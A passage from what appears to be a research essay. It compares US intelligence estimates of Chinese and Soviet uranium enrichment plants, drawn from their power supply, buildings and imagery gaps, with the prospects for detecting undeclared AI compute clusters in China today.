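| September 1963 | Plant looked complete, but analysts judged that it was not running | Staff were starting the machines in groups |
| August 1964 | Plant incomplete and behind schedule | It had made 90 percent uranium-235 since January and had run in full since July |

The US intelligence community's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) contains the fullest published account of the plant's power supply. It reports that a nearby hydroelectric station, apparently meant for the plant, still needed much work. However, two power lines now ran to the site from a thermal power station at Lanzhou, and one of them seemed complete. The site also had a substation, and workers had begun installing transformers beside the main building.

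The analysts were more concerned about floor area than electricity. They believed the building was large enough to make low-enriched uranium for reactors, but weapon-grade uranium would need at least twice the space. An empty area inside the security fence seemed to be meant for a second building. Allowing time to build and equip it, they estimated that China could make weapon-grade uranium in 1966 at the earliest, and more likely in 1968 or 1969. China produced weapon-grade uranium six months after they finished the estimate.

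The two transformers were a poor indicator of whether the plant was running. If all 38 carried equal loads, two could supply about 5 percent of the plant's power, which may have been enough for the first machines. According to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translation, Chinese engineers had replaced the Soviet start-up plan with one that brought the machines online in nine groups. They could collect weapon-grade uranium once the fifth group was running, half a year earlier than under the Soviet plan. AI companies also open their sites in stages, as Huawei has done at Horinger, so a half-finished substation may already supply a working cluster.

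The analysts were right to mention the thermal station, because it mattered sooner than the long-run supply they expected. A data center builder can make the same substitution, as in the plan for Abilene, which called for gas turbines before grid power.

### Why the uranium came as a surprise

In early August 1964, American satellites photographed a 325-foot tower and instrument bunkers at Lop Nor, in Xinjiang. The US intelligence community's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*, dated August 26, concluded that this was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. But it predicted that the test would not come until after the end of the year, because China would not have enough bomb material before then.

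That prediction depended on a reactor that analysts thought they had found at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. They believed it had started in late 1963 or early 1964. China would need at least 18 months from then to prepare a plutonium device, so the earliest date for a test was mid-1965. The declassified text calls the Lanzhou plant incomplete and apparently behind schedule, and has nothing about its power supply.

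The analysts found it odd that China would prepare a test site with no bomb to test. They attributed this to the uneven progress of other Chinese projects and the remoteness of Lop Nor. They also admitted that a second reactor might exist, since they had photographed only about half of the places suitable for one.

China tested its bomb on October 16, seven weeks after the estimate. The date was not a complete surprise. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) shows that the US Air Force had argued in 1962 that the test would come in 1963 or 1964. In September 1964 the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time, and at the end of the month the State Department publicly warned that a test might be near. The CIA still thought the weight of evidence pointed to a later date.

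The bigger surprise came when the Air Force analyzed debris from the explosion and found enriched uranium instead of plutonium. *The Chinese Test* (Hughes 1964), a memorandum from the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, describes the experts' confusion. Most had believed that the single building at Lanzhou could not make weapon-grade uranium. When they reconsidered, they found several ways it might have done so, but thought each was barely feasible.

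The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964) offered another explanation for the uranium, suggesting that Lanzhou had worked in batches, which would let a short cascade enrich the same material repeatedly. The US intelligence community's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (February 1965) favored the view that a second, electromagnetic process had finished the enrichment. Zhang describes no second stage and credits Lanzhou with all of the enrichment.

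Analysts had therefore dismissed the real source of the material. They had also wrongly counted a reactor at Baotou as a source. Zhang lists only two Chinese reactors that made plutonium for weapons, neither of them at Baotou, and the first began operating in October 1966, two years after the test. Analysts made both errors because they judged what a building could do by comparing its outside with familiar designs. An analyst who assumes that a building with little cooling on its roof holds no AI chips is making a similar judgment.

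An early mistake in measuring the Lanzhou hall also affected estimates of its capacity for decades, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The CIA believed, however, it could measure the sides of a building to within 5 feet on a clear U-2 picture, according to its *Chinese Industry From Air*.

Electricity did help after the test, when Hughes considered whether China might have a second diffusion plant that nobody had found. Photographs could not exclude it, but such a plant would have needed more power than seemed compatible with what the Americans knew of the Chinese grid. This conclusion was correct, since China did not begin its second diffusion plant until 1966.

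### One large load in a much larger grid

The same reasoning would be much weaker today because the Chinese grid has grown so much. The table compares the two enrichment plants with a 1 GW cluster. The Lanzhou load is a rough calculation from Zhang's figure for the plant's design capacity, and assumes that diffusion plants of the period used 2,500 to 5,000 kWh per standard unit of enrichment work.

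| | Verkh Neyvinsk, 1958 | Lanzhou, 1964 | AI cluster in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | about 910 MW | 30–60 MW | 1,000 MW |
| National generating capacity | about 54 GW | about 14 GW | 3,890 GW |
| Load as a share of capacity | 1.7% | 0.2–0.4% | 0.03% |
| Load with the same share in China in 2025 | 65 GW | 8–17 GW | 1 GW |

Wind and solar plants inflate the 2025 capacity figure because they seldom run at full output. Even at half that figure, a cluster would have to draw more than 30 GW to be as prominent as Verkh Neyvinsk was. The cluster's builder could also take power from existing stations, whereas the Soviet Union built a new one at Nizhnyaya Tura for its atomic sites.

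### Connections, neighbors and construction time

A large site's own grid connection is still good evidence. With modern conductors, three or four 220 kV lines could supply a 1 GW cluster with one in reserve, compared with the ten lines at Verkh Neyvinsk. Satellites can follow such lines more easily than balloons could. An observer who found them could estimate the site's maximum power draw, even if the substation was indoors.

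Reeves also had few ordinary sites to rule out. In the Urals in 1958, a large substation that served no city probably supplied either a known factory, such as the aluminum plant at Kamensk, or an atomic site. In China today, such a substation could supply one of many smelters, steelworks, chemical plants or declared data centers.

Security is also less helpful for finding AI clusters than it was for finding Soviet nuclear plants. The Soviet Union built its main nuclear plants in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps. Bukharin describes double fences, armed guards and a surrounding zone where visitors could not pick mushrooms. These measures made the sites conspicuous from the air. An undeclared AI cluster could use the same kinds of guards and face scanners as any commercial data center.

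Splitting a cluster among many sites is more practical than splitting an enrichment plant was. A diffusion cascade is one chain of machines joined by pipes, so most of its load has to be in one place. Twenty data centers can share a training run over communication lines, at some extra cost. Reeves's method could have found a single 170 MW site in the Urals, but it would have had little chance of finding twenty 8.5 MW sites on lines below 110 kV, because the wall diagram did not show those lines.

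Construction is now much faster. China took nearly six years from the start of work at Lanzhou to produce weapon-grade uranium, while a data center in Ulanqab takes 6 to 12 months to build. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus there grew from 38 to 221 MW of IT power in the second half of 2025. If an analyst had taken five months to interpret a picture from July, as Reeves did with his, the estimate would have been too low by a factor of almost six by the time it was finished.

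Photographs have also become more frequent. The 1963 estimate cites no photographs of Lanzhou taken between September 1959 and March 1963, a gap that covered more than half of the construction period. At Horinger, Building 5 opened during a 14-week gap between photographs.

Clouds caused an even longer gap in satellite imagery of China's second diffusion plant, in a gorge at Jinkouhe in Sichuan. According to Arms Control Wonk, the last good image before the American estimates of 1972 and 1974 dated from August 1968, when the substation was already finished. Those estimates put full operation in late 1974 and 1975, but the plant had started in 1970. Radar satellites can now take images through clouds, but these would not show whether a cooling fan was turning.

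### Hiding heat and controlling foreign staff

Soviet planners were considering by 1945 how cooling could reveal a nuclear site. In a letter quoted by Bukharin, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, warned that cooling towers at the first plutonium complex would give off large clouds of steam, especially in winter, and proposed using lake water instead. The lake could serve as a landmark for enemy aircraft, but the area had many lakes of similar shape. The Soviets built the complex at the lakeside site, near Kyshtym. A data center builder could likewise use a lake or river to avoid most of the rooftop cooling that Epoch AI measured at Horinger, though the water intake and discharge might then be visible.

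By 1965, American intelligence had nevertheless identified all the Soviet centers that made bomb material. Much of the West's first information about the program came from German and Austrian scientists who had worked in it after the war. The Soviet government kept the Germans away from direct work on weapons and made them wait two years before going home. One returning engineer, Gernot Zippe, then patented in the West a centrifuge design that Soviet engineers regarded as their own. The Soviet government did not protest, because doing so would have revealed that it was using the design.
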